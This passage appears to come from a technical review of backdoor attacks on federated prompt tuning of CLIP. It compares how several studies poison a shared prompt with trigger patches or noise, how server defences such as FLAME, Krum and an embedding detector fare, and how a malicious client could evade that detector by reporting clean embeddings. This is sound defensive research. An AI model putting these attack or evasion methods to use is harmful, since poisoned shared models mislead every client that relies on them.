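where hₗ(x′) is the output of layer l for the triggered image. The attacker minimises L_text + λ · L_layer, with λ setting the balance. With L_text alone, the patch might bring the final embedding close to the target's name while the earlier layers still respond quite differently than they do to real images of that class. L_layer discourages this. In a test on Caltech101 with text prompts, the attack reached an average ASR of 66.38% with L_text alone, 59.25% with L_layer alone and 90.36% with both.

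One version of the attack trains the patch on the malicious client's own images, and the other trains it on images from 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

### Adapting the patch and poisoning the prompt

The second stage takes place during federated training. When the malicious client receives the shared prompt P, it replaces z_t with the class vector that P produces for the target. It keeps P fixed and trains the patch a little further with the same two-part loss. Then it fixes the patch and trains the prompt to minimise

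E[ −log p(y | x) ] + E[ −log p(t | x′) ]

The first term keeps ordinary images in their correct class y. The second moves triggered images to the target class t, excluding images that already belong to t. The client uploads the prompt without scaling it and does not share the patch.

Because the patch produces most of the effect, a small change to the prompt may be enough, and a small change survives averaging more easily. That would explain why one client among 20 succeeds here without scaling up its update, while the single malicious client in Zhao and colleagues, which used a fixed trigger word, achieved almost nothing.

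The 20 clients each hold five classes that no other client has. Every client takes part in all 20 rounds and makes one pass over its data per round. The target is always the first class of the dataset. *ShadowFPT* covers nine settings, combining three datasets (Caltech101, Flowers and UCF101, a collection of human actions) with three kinds of prompt (text, visual and joint).

The paper doesn't discuss one side effect of how the classes are divided. The attacker needs real images of the target class for its prototypes, and if it uses its own, no honest client has any to train the prompt on. It is hard to say whether this helps the attacker. Dai and Li found that backdoors in ordinary classifiers faded sooner when honest clients had no images of the target class, but they measured this after the attack had ended.

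### Older attacks on a shared prompt

*ShadowFPT* also ran eight older attacks in the same federation, which gives the most direct evidence on whether they carry over to prompts. The table shows each attack's mean ASR across the three datasets under plain averaging.

| Attack | Text prompt | Visual prompt | Joint prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 70.8% | 39.1% | 73.0% | 60.9% |
| PFedBA | 26.1% | 51.4% | 57.9% | 45.1% |
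| Blended | 34.9% | 24.2% | 51.7% | 37.0% |
| Bad-PFL | 9.8% | 13.8% | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| CerP | 6.9% | 9.5% | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| BadNets | 3.2% | 3.6% | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| FCBA | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Neurotoxin | 4.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| *ShadowFPT*, ImageNet version | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

A3FL and PFedBA, which did best among the older attacks, both fit the trigger to the current model. BadNets uses a fixed pattern and mostly failed. Dao and colleagues found the same ranking when clients trained all the weights of a classifier. Neurotoxin did worst, but it is designed to make a backdoor last, and the experiment measured only whether one appeared.

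The older attacks look weaker in the paper's main comparison, which averages ASR over the nine settings and nine aggregation rules. The best older attack in each setting averaged 34.56%, while the new attack averaged 97.67% with ImageNet images and 95.63% with the client's own. But most of the nine rules are defences, so an older attack's average depends on both its strength and the server's ability to stop it. On Caltech101 with text prompts, A3FL averaged 19.81%, reaching 65% and 92% under two of the rules and staying below 20% under the other seven. Plain averaging is the better test of whether a prompt can carry the backdoor at all, and A3FL sometimes worked almost perfectly under it. On Flowers with text prompts, it reached 97.9%, slightly more than the new attack did with the client's own images.

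It's unclear whether the comparison was fair. The paper doesn't give the older attacks' trigger sizes or explain how their settings were chosen. In its original tests, A3FL used a 5 × 5 pixel square on 32 × 32 images, which covers 2.4% of the image. On a 224 × 224 image, the same square would cover 0.05%, while a square covering the same share of the image would measure 35 × 35, slightly larger than the new attack's patch. The new attack also has a preparation stage, and in one version extra images, that the older attacks may have lacked. CerP and FCBA rely on several malicious clients working together, but they had only one in this comparison.

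This federation also had no run that trained all of a model's weights, so BadNets may have failed either because a prompt does not easily learn fixed patterns or because averaging diluted the update from a single attacker that did not scale it up, as happens with full models.

Some of the figures for the older attacks also look wrong. On Flowers, PFedBA's clean accuracies for text and joint prompts agree to within 0.01 points under all nine rules. Its ASRs for the two kinds of prompt are identical under two rules and differ by exactly 30 or 40 points under five others. On Caltech101, Bad-PFL has the same nine ASRs for text prompts as for visual ones. Separate training runs would almost never match like this. PFedBA is the best older attack in six of the nine settings, so the 34.56% depends heavily on its numbers. A3FL's results don't repeat in this way, so the 60.9% is more reliable, although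 the paper reports no repeated runs and has no accompanying code.

The attack's effect on clean accuracy is also less certain than it seems. The paper reports differences of about one or two percentage points in most settings, but these are relative to the best older attack, and it gives no accuracy for a federation without an attacker. An attack that rarely succeeds can serve as a rough substitute for that baseline. On Flowers with text prompts and plain averaging, Neurotoxin had an ASR of only 3.3% and left clean accuracy at 71.8%. The ImageNet version of the new attack left it at 63.1%, a loss of 8.7 points that an operator could notice.

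### What the patch achieves without any poisoning

*ShadowFPT* compared versions of its attack in one experiment, on Caltech101 with text prompts, and averaged the results over the nine aggregation rules. The ASR was 21.32% with a random trigger, 49.75% with the prepared patch but without the second stage, and 90.36% with the full attack.

The middle figure is important because it measures the attack without the second stage, when nobody has poisoned the prompt. The patch still sends half of all images to the attacker's class, which is 55% of the full attack's success rate. In this respect the patch behaves like a universal adversarial perturbation, as IBA's trigger partly did in tests by Dao and colleagues.

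The other 40.61 points can't all be attributed to poisoning either, because the second stage has two steps, adapting the patch to the current prompt and poisoning the prompt, and the experiment seems to have removed both. Adapting the patch doesn't tamper with the model, and an attacker who did only that, and otherwise behaved honestly, might have done better than 49.75%. The paper doesn't include a run with adaptation but without poisoning, which would separate the two effects.

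The random trigger's 21.32% rate is harder to interpret. Caltech101 has about 100 classes, so a meaningless patch on an honest prompt should produce the target class about 1% of the time. BadNets, which poisons the prompt with a fixed pattern, averaged 0.27% in the same setting. A rate this far above both figures suggests that the attacker in this run skipped only the preparation and still adapted the patch and poisoned the prompt. If so, the second stage alone achieved 21.32% and the first stage alone 49.75%, so preparing the patch mattered more than what the client did during training.

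Without poisoning, the ASR also varied with the aggregation rule. It was 25.17% with Krum and 31.99% with FLTrust. *ShadowFPT* describes the unpoisoned trigger as fragile under these defences, but if all the uploaded prompts were honest, the defences had no malicious prompt to remove. A more likely reason is that each rule produces a different shared prompt, with slightly different class vectors, and the patch had been trained for the hand-written templates. This again suggests that adapting the patch, without poisoning, would recover some of the lost ASR.

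The Caltech101 result may understate how well the patch works on an honest prompt. CLIP classifies Caltech101 more accurately than Flowers or UCF101, so Caltech101 images probably lie further from the class boundaries and are harder to push across. The full attack also had its lowest ASRs on Caltech101. The patch might do better on an honest prompt with the other two datasets, but the paper reports no test of this.

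### Universal perturbations against an untouched CLIP

Research on attacking CLIP without any access to its training makes the 49.75% less surprising. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, describe how to make a single perturbation δ that moves any image towards a chosen text. They look for the δ that maximises

E[ cos(f(x + δ), g(target text)) ]

where g is the text encoder. This is the same goal as minimising L_text, with noise over the whole image in place of a patch. They also describe a patch version. The two papers even share an author, Xingjun Ma.

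Most of their results concern an untargeted version, which pushes an image's embedding away from its original position. They measure ASR as the share of the original accuracy that is lost. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the ASR is 75%, regardless of which wrong classes the model predicts. These figures therefore aren't comparable with those for backdoors.

Huang and colleagues trained a perturbation on a pool of 64 CLIP encoders so that it would work on encoders the attacker has never seen. At each step they used the 16 encoders that looked most worth attacking, mainly those the perturbation had so far failed to fool. It could change each pixel value by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255. On nine encoders outside the pool, its ASR averaged 75.6% across eight classification datasets, compared with 48.4% for a perturbation trained on a single encoder.

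Every client in federated prompt tuning has the encoder, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which one to target. In *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), a perturbation made on one CLIP vision transformer disrupted about 95% of searches between images and captions with that same encoder, but 64% to 73% with a CLIP encoder of another type. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024), one small universal patch cut the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP from 77.85% to 12.15% on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs.

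Causing any error is easier than causing one particular error, so these numbers don't show how often an untouched CLIP would choose the attacker's class. They do show that a single pattern can fool the encoder on nearly any input. Huang and colleagues have also published a collection of ready-made perturbations, some aimed at specific texts. Someone could try these on a federation's finished model without having joined the federation.

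### Two views of what counts

Many definitions of a backdoor require tampering. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines backdoor attacks as attacks during training that embed hidden behaviour in a model, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) likewise describes the central idea as poisoning the model so that a trigger works. On this view, the patch's success with an unpoisoned prompt is an ordinary adversarial attack, and only the increase in success caused by poisoning counts as a backdoor.

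Other researchers care less about where the trigger's effect comes from. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) computes a universal perturbation on a clean model, uses it as the trigger for poisoning another model, and treats the result as a backdoor with a more effective trigger. Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, do the same for an attack that leaves all the training labels correct. They found that the perturbation alone wasn't enough for high success rates, and that they also had to craft the poisoned images so that training on them pushed the model toward the attacker's goal. A trigger can therefore be a universal perturbation and still depend on poisoning for most of its effect.

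The broader view has a practical argument behind it: someone who relies on the model suffers the same harm in both cases.

Neither the reach of a trigger nor its secrecy separates the two kinds of attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* distinguishes backdoors by their reach, since one trigger works on any input and on any model poisoned with it. The perturbations of Huang and colleagues have the same reach, or close to it, without poisoning. As for secrecy, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) showed that people who had never seen the original trigger could construct others that worked, so anyone with access to a poisoned model can attack it.

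Size is a more promising criterion, because a backdoored class should need an unusually small perturbation. But *Universal Soldier* (2023), which uses this idea to detect backdoors, warns that in larger datasets a class's natural features can be strong enough to produce perturbations about as small as a trigger. The model's answer doesn't help at all because, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out, a perturbation that reaches the target class in a poisoned model may be using the backdoor or some unrelated weakness.

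The right remedy depends on whether the same pattern would have worked if nobody had poisoned the model. Excluding the malicious client or retraining the prompt can undo what poisoning added, but neither changes the encoder's own response to the patch. Defending against that response would require a more robust encoder or a check on incoming images. An operator estimating total risk can reasonably count both effects together, but only the effect that poisoning added is evidence of whether a small shared prompt can carry a backdoor.

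### The control that every study needs

Measuring that part takes one extra run. The federation trains again with the same data, clients and number of rounds, but the malicious client behaves honestly. The experimenter then applies the attacker's final trigger δ to both models and computes

gain = ASR(δ, attacked prompt) − ASR(δ, honest prompt)

This comparison can still overstate what poisoning adds, because the attacker fitted δ to the attacked prompt. A stricter comparison would also train a fresh trigger against the honest prompt, with the same number of steps. Suppose the attacker's trigger has an ASR of 90% on the attacked prompt and 50% on the honest prompt, while a fresh trigger reaches 80% on the honest prompt. The first comparison gives a gain of 40 points, but poisoning raises the highest ASR the attacker can get by only 10 points, from 80% to 90%.

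None of the three CLIP studies reports the stricter comparison, and only *ShadowFPT* reports anything close to the simple one. Its 49.75% figure covers one dataset and one kind of prompt, and the patch in that run had not undergone the later adaptation. It is therefore unclear how much of the 97.67% average over nine settings is due to the encoder and how much is due to poisoning.

*BadPromptFL* states that the original model has an ASR of zero before any prompt tuning. Its tables have only dashes in place of those figures, so it isn't clear that anyone applied the trigger to that model. An exact zero would also be surprising, because the untuned model with the ResNet-50 encoder classifies only 37.5% of the satellite images correctly, and some of its many errors would normally fall on the target class by chance. The right baseline would in any case be a model with an honestly tuned prompt,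 since tuning moves the class vectors.

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings in *BadPromptFL* hints that the attack's noise has a strong effect by itself, since many triggered images lie apart from clean ones. *BadPromptFL* attributes this separation to the poisoned prompts. But if the plot shows image embeddings, as its caption suggests, the prompts can't be the cause, because fixed text tokens never enter the image encoder.

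*SABRE-FL* has no control of this kind, but one test of its defence comes close. The test removed both malicious clients from the average, along with one or two honest clients by mistake, so the shared prompt contained only honest contributions.

| Dataset | ASR with the malicious clients | ASR without them and one honest client | ASR without them and two honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
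| DTD | 34.8% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Food101 | 20.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Even these low figures include some images that already belonged to the target class, because the study's ASR formula doesn't exclude them. Pets has 37 breeds, so these images could account for nearly 3 percentage points.

In *SABRE-FL*, then, the noise had little effect without poisoning. This counts against the idea that noise alone causes most of the errors on Aircraft, because the ASR should then have stayed high after the malicious clients were gone. The poisoned prompt, or the generator that adapts it to each image, must have caused most of the errors. The evidence is indirect, since the paper doesn't explain which client's noise it used for testing, and the two Aircraft figures are far apart.

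The difference from the prepared patch's 49.75% is probably due to the triggers. A patch that can take any colour and is prepared in its own stage can exploit the encoder much more than faint noise can. How much of an attack on a prompt is really a backdoor may therefore depend mainly on how strong a trigger the attacker can use.

### Attackers who leave, scale their updates or miss rounds

In *ShadowFPT* and *BadPromptFL*, the malicious clients take part until the end of training, and *SABRE-FL* doesn't test what happens after they leave either. So nobody has measured how long a backdoor in a shared prompt survives without them. *BadPromptFL* argues that its attackers need not stay long because the ASR rises early, but an early rise doesn't show that the backdoor would last after they left.

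Honest training changes only the prompt, so after the attacker leaves, the ASR should fall towards the level the trigger reaches on an honest prompt and stay there. That level might be about 50% for the patch on Caltech101, and it would be a few per cent on most datasets for the noise in *SABRE-FL*. The threshold for measuring persistence has to be above that level. With a threshold of 25%, a patch that keeps an ASR of 50% would look like a permanent backdoor even if no trace of the poisoning remained.

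An attacker can also stop poisoning and remain in the federation. It still receives each new prompt and can keep adapting its trigger while uploading honest updates, so the server would have no poisoned update to find.

None of the three studies scales its updates. Scaling might help most where the trigger is weak and the attack depends more on the prompt, as with faint noise on Pets, but it might also ruin the prompt. A simple first test would repeat one of the attacks with the malicious prompt's change multiplied by 2, 5 and 20, and record clean accuracy and ASR.

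The studies also don't test how client sampling affects the attacks. All clients join every round in *ShadowFPT* and *BadPromptFL*, where client sampling appears only in the convergence proof. *SABRE-FL* mentions sampling in its background section but reports no test that varies it. If the server in *ShadowFPT* picked two of the 20 clients at random in each of the 20 rounds, the malicious client would take part twice on average and would have a 12% chance of never taking part. The poisoned prompt would then contribute much less. The prepared patch would be unaffected, since its first stage needs only the public encoder and some images.

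## Can a server detect a poisoned prompt?

A server can filter prompts with the same rules it would use for weights, because it receives a list of numbers in both cases. All three studies that attacked shared CLIP prompts also tried some of these rules, with conflicting results. FLAME, which clusters the clients' updates, clips them and adds noise, stopped most of one attack but had almost no effect on another.

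### General defences on shared prompts

In *SABRE-FL*, a quarter of the clients train on images with faint noise. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under four general defences and under the study's detector, which examines image embeddings instead of prompts.

| Defence | Flowers | Pets | DTD | Aircraft | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 41.7% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 93.9% | 20.6% |
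| Clipping | 22.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 86.2% | 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3% | 5.6% | 31.0% | 83.1% | 6.4% |
| Median | 10.4% | 5.3% | 28.1% | 79.4% | 5.5% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| Embedding detector | 1.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

None of these defences lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points. Clipping did little to reduce the ASR, just as it does little against unscaled updates to full models. On Pets and DTD, the ASR was higher with clipping than without it. The median cut the ASR by at least two thirds on Flowers, Pets and Food101 but left most of the backdoor in place on Aircraft. FLAME was the only general defence that worked reasonably well on all five datasets.

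*BadPromptFL* tested defences against attackers who share a trigger, with data divided so that no two clients held the same class. Besides Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, it tested differential privacy, which adds noise to the clients' gradients, and Multi Metric, which looks for updates with an unusual size or direction. Each cell in the next table gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy.

| Defence | EuroSAT, ResNet-50 | EuroSAT, ViT | DTD, ResNet-50 | DTD, ViT |
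|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP, no attack | – / 37.5% | – / 47.5% | – / 40.4% | – / 43.1% |
| Plain averaging | 93.2% / 76.3% | 99.5% / 75.2% | 82.3% / 61.1% | 71.5% / 65.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.8% / 76.2% | 93.3% / 77.4% | 81.8% / 59.2% | 83.4% / 64.8% |
| Gradient noise | 80.0% / 28.3% | 89.4% / 39.7% | 14.0% / 42.1% | 38.7% / 39.8% |
| FoolsGold | 0.4% / 32.1% | 35.1% / 42.1% | 1.8% / 40.5% | 57.9% / 43.8% |
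| Multi Metric | 99.9% / 67.3% | 6.2% / 76.8% | 53.1% / 55.8% | 2.1% / 66.4% |

Clean accuracy should be compared with that of untuned CLIP, which anyone can use with a hand-written prompt and no federation. With gradient noise, the tuned prompt was less accurate than untuned CLIP in seven of the ten combinations of dataset and encoder that the study tested. With FoolsGold, it was also less accurate in seven, and it never beat untuned CLIP by more than 3.5 points. The low ASRs under FoolsGold therefore came with the loss of nearly everything the clients had learned.

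Multi Metric preserved accuracy much better, but its protection was erratic. On EuroSAT, it reduced the ASR to 6.2% with one encoder but left it at 99.9% with the other. A small difference between the prompts may explain this gap if it determined whether the filter excluded the attackers, but the study doesn't report which clients the filter removed. Some of the study's figures also repeat unexpectedly, such as Multi-Krum's ASR with ResNet-50, which is 88.88% on both Caltech101 and Flowers. Individual results therefore deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

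*ShadowFPT* tested the defences against a single attacker among 20 clients. The next table compares A3FL, an older attack that optimises its trigger, to the version of the new attack that prepares its patch on ImageNet images. Each figure is the mean ASR over three datasets and three kinds of prompt. Among the defences in the table, LaSA sparsifies each update layer by layer before filtering, and bucketing averages the updates of randomly grouped clients before applying a robust rule.

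| Server rule | A3FL | Prepared patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.9% | 98.3% |
| Bucketing | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| FoolsGold | 23.2% | 96.9% |
| FLTrust | 22.0% | 98.3% |
| LaSA | 15.7% | 97.9% |
| FLAME | 13.2% | 97.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.5% | 98.0% |
| CRFL | 7.1% | 96.9% |
| Krum | 6.6% | 96.6% |

The patch's average ASR stayed above 96% under every rule. Some individual results were lower. On Caltech101 with text prompts, the ASR was 83.8% under FoolsGold, and when the attacker prepared the patch on its own images, FLAME reduced it to 69.2%. CRFL, which clips the shared parameters and adds noise, lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 69.0% while giving almost no extra protection.

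### Why the studies disagree about FLAME

Differences between the federations can't explain the whole disagreement, because in *ShadowFPT*'s own federation FLAME reduced A3FL's success rate from 60.9% to 13.2% but barely affected the patch. The two attacks also differ in where they act.

Even a perfect filter on prompts removes only the attack success rate (ASR) that poisoning added, so the trigger still has the ASR it would have on an honest prompt. For the noise in *SABRE-FL*, that ASR was small, between 0.4% and 17.2% on four datasets. For the prepared patch on Caltech101, it was about 50%, even before the attacker adapted the patch to the shared prompt.

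*ShadowFPT* gives another explanation, which is that its malicious prompts get past the filters because they look like honest ones. As evidence, it plots the clients' prompts along the two directions in which they vary most. The prompts from older attacks lie well away from the honest group, while the new attack's prompt lies almost at the centre of that group. The plot supports the explanation, but a text prompt has thousands of dimensions, and a filter that uses all of them might still find a difference that the plot doesn't show.

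Krum keeps one client's prompt and discards the other 19. On Caltech101 with text prompts, the patch had an ASR of 25.2% under Krum without the second stage of the attack and 84.7% with it. Krum may often have picked the malicious prompt, which then replaced the shared prompt completely. It may instead have picked honest prompts, in which case the attacker gained the extra 59.5 points just by adapting the patch to them. A better filter would help only in the first case. A list of the clients that Krum selected would show which happened, but the paper reports only accuracy and ASR.

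In *BadPromptFL*, malicious clients upload similar prompts because they train on nearly the same trigger, while honest clients with different classes upload dissimilar ones. Multi-Krum favours updates that lie close together, so it may have selected the attackers' prompts as if they were the majority. FoolsGold penalises similarity, so it should work better against this attack, and its ASRs were lower. On Caltech101 with ResNet-50, however, the ASR under FoolsGold was still 77.8%, although the prompt was no more accurate than an untuned one. Either the attackers' prompts still got past FoolsGold, or the noise works on that dataset even when the prompt contributes very little.

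### A detector that looks at embeddings

The detector in *SABRE-FL* relies on the fact that a trigger has to move an image's embedding in order to work. If the shift is large enough to change CLIP's answer, a small network might learn to recognise it. The method has five steps:

1. Before federated training, the server takes images from Caltech101, a public dataset unrelated to the clients' task, and adds optimised noise to some of them.
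2. It computes the embeddings of the clean and noisy images with CLIP's frozen encoder and trains a network D to tell them apart. The network has 512 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and about 66,000 weights.
3. In each round, every client sends the embeddings of its training images along with its prompt.
4. The server gives each client the score S = (1/n) Σ D(zⱼ), where n is the client's number of images, zⱼ is the embedding of image j, and D is 1 if the network classifies the embedding as noisy and 0 otherwise.
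5. The server drops the m clients with the highest scores, where m is the number it assumes to be malicious, and averages the other prompts.

The network doesn't have to classify every image correctly, because a client's score averages over many images. If the network wrongly flags 5% of clean images and misses 5% of noisy ones, an honest client scores about 0.05, and a malicious client that has added noise to half of its images scores about 0.50. On the five datasets not used in its training, the network classified more than 90% of embeddings correctly.

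The paper supports the method with a lemma, but the experiments are better evidence. According to the lemma, if every trigger moves an embedding by more than some distance ε and the network makes almost no errors in training, the network should also work on new clients. This doesn't follow from the distance alone, because the condition compares a noisy image with the clean version of the same image, and the server never has both. The server needs noisy embeddings to differ from clean ones in general, but the embeddings of ordinary photographs may differ from one another by far more than ε.

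In the main experiments, the detector had the lowest ASR on all five datasets. It probably caught every malicious client there, because on Pets, DTD and Food101 the remaining ASR was about the same as in a test where the server was certain to have removed them all. However, its ASR was only 1.3 to 3.4 points lower than FLAME's on four datasets and 8.8 points lower on Aircraft. Two Aircraft runs with no malicious clients in the average differed by 16.8 points, so even the largest gap could be due to chance. The detector was also given the number of malicious clients, while FLAME was not.

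The detector still worked well when the noise changed. The next table shows its results when the attacker halved or doubled the noise limit, and when the server trained the network on Flowers instead of Caltech101.

| Test | Pets | DTD | Aircraft | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the noise | 4.3% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Twice the noise | 4.6% | 4.6% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Network trained on Flowers | 4.4% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

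The choice of public dataset therefore seems to matter little. But in all these tests the attacker made its noise by the same method that the server used to prepare the network's training examples. A visible patch or a natural object such as sunglasses may shift embeddings differently. *ShadowFPT* discusses the detector and argues that its own attack undermines such defences, but the detector is not among the nine rules it tested. Its patch could be hard to recognise, because the attacker trains it to make the encoder's layers respond as they do to real images of the target class.

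With 32 clients, the detector left more of the backdoor in place.

| Dataset | ASR without the detector | ASR with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 43.5% | 8.5% |
| Pets | 25.9% | 7.2% |
| DTD | 46.8% | 14.1% |
| Aircraft | 89.9% | 24.7% |
| Food101 | 32.2% | 2.8% |

It is unclear whether the larger number of clients explains the 32-client results. The paper also describes a test in which the server deliberately kept some malicious clients. With two attackers remaining, clean accuracy and ASR on Pets and DTD are identical to the 32-client figures. The 32-client results may therefore come from runs in which two of the eight attackers stayed in the average.

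### What the server has to know and clients have to reveal

The server must choose m without knowing how many clients are malicious. If m is too low, some attackers remain. In the test that deliberately missed some attackers, increasing the number left from one to four raised the ASR from 11.3% to 25.5% on DTD and from 4.7% to 10.1% on Pets.

In the paper's tests, setting m high enough to remove one or two honest clients along with the attackers hardly changed clean accuracy. Setting m too high could do more harm in a federation like that of *ShadowFPT*, where each of 20 clients holds five classes that no other client has. A server that dropped five honest clients there would lose all the training data for 25 classes, and it would do so in every round, even without an attack, because the rule always removes m clients.

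More seriously, the detector examines the images a client says it trained on, not the prompt. Nothing verifies that the prompt was trained on those images. A malicious client can train on noisy images but send embeddings of its original photographs. Its score will then be as low as an honest client's, however accurate the network is. With a fixed text prompt, those embeddings come from the frozen encoder alone, so the poisoning does not affect them.

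*SABRE-FL* assumes that the attacker controls the device, since its malicious clients optimise noise and prompt together, which intact software would not do. An attacker with that much access can also choose what to report. An attacker who could only alter the stored images, while intact software did the training and reporting, could not cheat in this way. The server could check a text prompt by training one itself on the submitted embeddings and comparing the two, but it would also need the images' labels and would have to repeat all of the clients' work.

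Honest clients must reveal more than in ordinary federated prompt tuning. A client with 100 images sends embeddings containing 51,200 numbers, 25 times as many as in a four-token prompt. The paper argues that the privacy risk is limited because the encoder was never trained on clients' data or to preserve image details, and because known reconstruction attacks need strong assumptions. It also points out that other forms of distributed training, such as split learning, share intermediate features too, and describes sharing embeddings as a trade-off between privacy and protection.

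The server's operator can learn what is in an image without reconstructing it, however. The operator can use CLIP to measure how well an embedding matches any text, such as "a photo of a passport" or the name of a disease. For a federation of hospitals, that could defeat the purpose of keeping the images local. But in one respect the detector protects privacy better than FLAME does. Because it doesn't examine prompts, the server could select the clients first and then use secure aggregation to add up their prompts without seeing any of them.

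### Uneven data

*SABRE-FL* includes an appendix that tests the detector on data divided with different Dirichlet parameters. The table gives the ASR without and with the detector.

| α | Aircraft | Food101 | Caltech101 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.7% → 0.1% | 36.0% → 3.0% | 22.3% → 8.4% | 5.8% → 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% → 33.0% | 14.7% → 2.4% | 22.1% → 8.5% | 10.8% → 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 85.7% → 4.4% | 36.1% → 33.2% | 30.9% → 8.3% | 17.9% → 4.7% |
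| 0.3 | 86.7% → 83.9% | 71.6% → 19.9% | 32.6% → 20.5% | 12.2% → 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 81.3% → 89.6% | 56.7% → 37.3% | 24.5% → 13.8% | 12.8% → 7.3% |

On Aircraft, the detector worked almost perfectly at α = 0.9 but was not useful at 0.3 or below. Its performance also declined with α on the other datasets, but less. The paper presents these results as a sign of robustness, but they support that claim only for fairly evenly distributed data.

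Although the network classifies each image separately, without information about which client holds it, it probably fails because its mistakes no longer average out across clients. Suppose it wrongly flags 60% of the clean photographs of one type of aircraft and very few of the others. If every client has a few photographs of that type, all the honest scores rise slightly. But if one honest client has almost only photographs of that type, its score approaches 0.60, and the server drops it before a malicious client that scores 0.50.

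Each such mistake also raises the attackers' share of the average, which could explain why the ASR on Aircraft at α = 0.1 was higher with the detector than without it.

The ranking rule may add to the problem. The paper treats a client's score and its number of flagged images as interchangeable, but they rank clients in the same order only if all clients have the same number of images. An honest client with 400 images and a 5% error rate has 20 flagged images, while a malicious client with 30 images has only 15 if the network flags half of them. Dirichlet divisions often produce clients that differ this much in size.

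*Index-only Backdoor Vetting for Secure Federated PEFT of Large Language Models* (2026) presents IndexGuard, another way of vetting clients, for federations that train only a small set of a language model's parameters. The paper analyses attackers who share a trigger while honest clients have uneven data, and reports that the defence preserved clean accuracy across several attacks and tuning methods. Multi-Krum failed under these conditions in *BadPromptFL*, but results on language models don't show how IndexGuard would handle a trigger that enters through CLIP's image encoder.

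### Inspecting the finished model

Even if the server can't identify malicious clients, someone could still examine the model after training. *BadPromptFL* tested three methods designed for ordinary classifiers, and none worked.

STRIP checks each incoming image. It blends the image with several others and measures how much the model's predictions vary, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Blending usually confuses the model. If it gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09. A strong trigger survives the blending and keeps the prediction on the target class, so probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of only 0.11. STRIP therefore treats low entropy as a warning.

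With the attack's noise, the entropies of triggered and clean images largely overlapped on four datasets and both encoders. The study attributes this to the attack's stealth. A simpler explanation is that the noise is weak. Blending two images equally halves a change of 8/255, and the other image obscures what remains, so the prediction becomes as unstable as for any clean image. STRIP might do better against a patch with strong colours. In a federation, each client would have to run STRIP on its own device, because the server doesn't see the images that people classify.

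Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger pattern for each class and flags a class if its pattern is unusually small (an anomaly index above 2). In *BadPromptFL*'s tests on DTD and EuroSAT, the highest index was 1.71, so the method flagged no class, even with 500 images that a server would not normally have. The attack's trigger is noise that covers the whole image, whereas the method searches for small patterns. A frozen encoder that already responds strongly to certain patterns could also let a small pattern push images into any class, so the attacker's class would not stand out.

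CLP removes the network channels that react most strongly to small changes in their input. A setting u controls how many it removes, and lower values remove more. At high values of u, neither clean accuracy nor ASR changed much. Below a certain value, both fell together, and the model was useless by the time the backdoor was gone. *BadPromptFL* concludes that the same neurons are involved in both ordinary and malicious behaviour.

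This attack puts the backdoor in the prompt and leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, so they contain no malicious neurons for CLP to find. Pruning can only make the encoders respond less to the noise, and it evidently damages their response to ordinary images just as much. It is better suited to backdoors in a model's weights. Here the operator could simply replace the prompt, which is only a few thousand numbers.

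### Repairing CLIP with a new prompt

Two methods for centralised models use prompts to counter backdoors. Both assume the reverse of the federated problem. An attacker has poisoned CLIP's encoders, and the defender keeps them frozen while training a benign prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images.

In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) present CBPT, a method that trains a separate text prompt for each class to move the boundaries between classes. They noticed that triggered images fall on the target class's side of the boundary but remain some distance from real images of that class, which leaves room to draw a new boundary between the two groups.

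The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method first makes a substitute. For each clean image v, it takes the most likely wrong class as a guess at the target and looks for a small noise pattern δ that minimises

cos(f(v + δ), f(v)) − cos(f(v + δ), f(v′))

where f is the image encoder and v′ is an image of the guessed class. This pushes the embedding away from the original image and towards v′. The method then trains the prompts to classify both the clean and the noisy image correctly. The choice of v′ matters. Against the BadCLIP attack that poisons the encoders, the ASR was 0.5% when v′ was the most distant image of the guessed class and 24.7% when it was the closest.

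Across seven attacks on ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 58.9%. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model, left the ASR of the BadCLIP attack at 94.4%. But giving each of 1,000 classes its own four prompt tokens takes about two million numbers, compared with 2,048 when all the classes share four tokens.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, change the image embeddings instead. They found that small alterations to an image shift CLIP's embeddings more than those of a network trained only on ImageNet, and they attribute this to the many features CLIP has learned that are irrelevant to any one task. Their method, RVPT, adds visual tokens to the later layers of the image encoder and trains them to minimise

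L_class + α · L_repel

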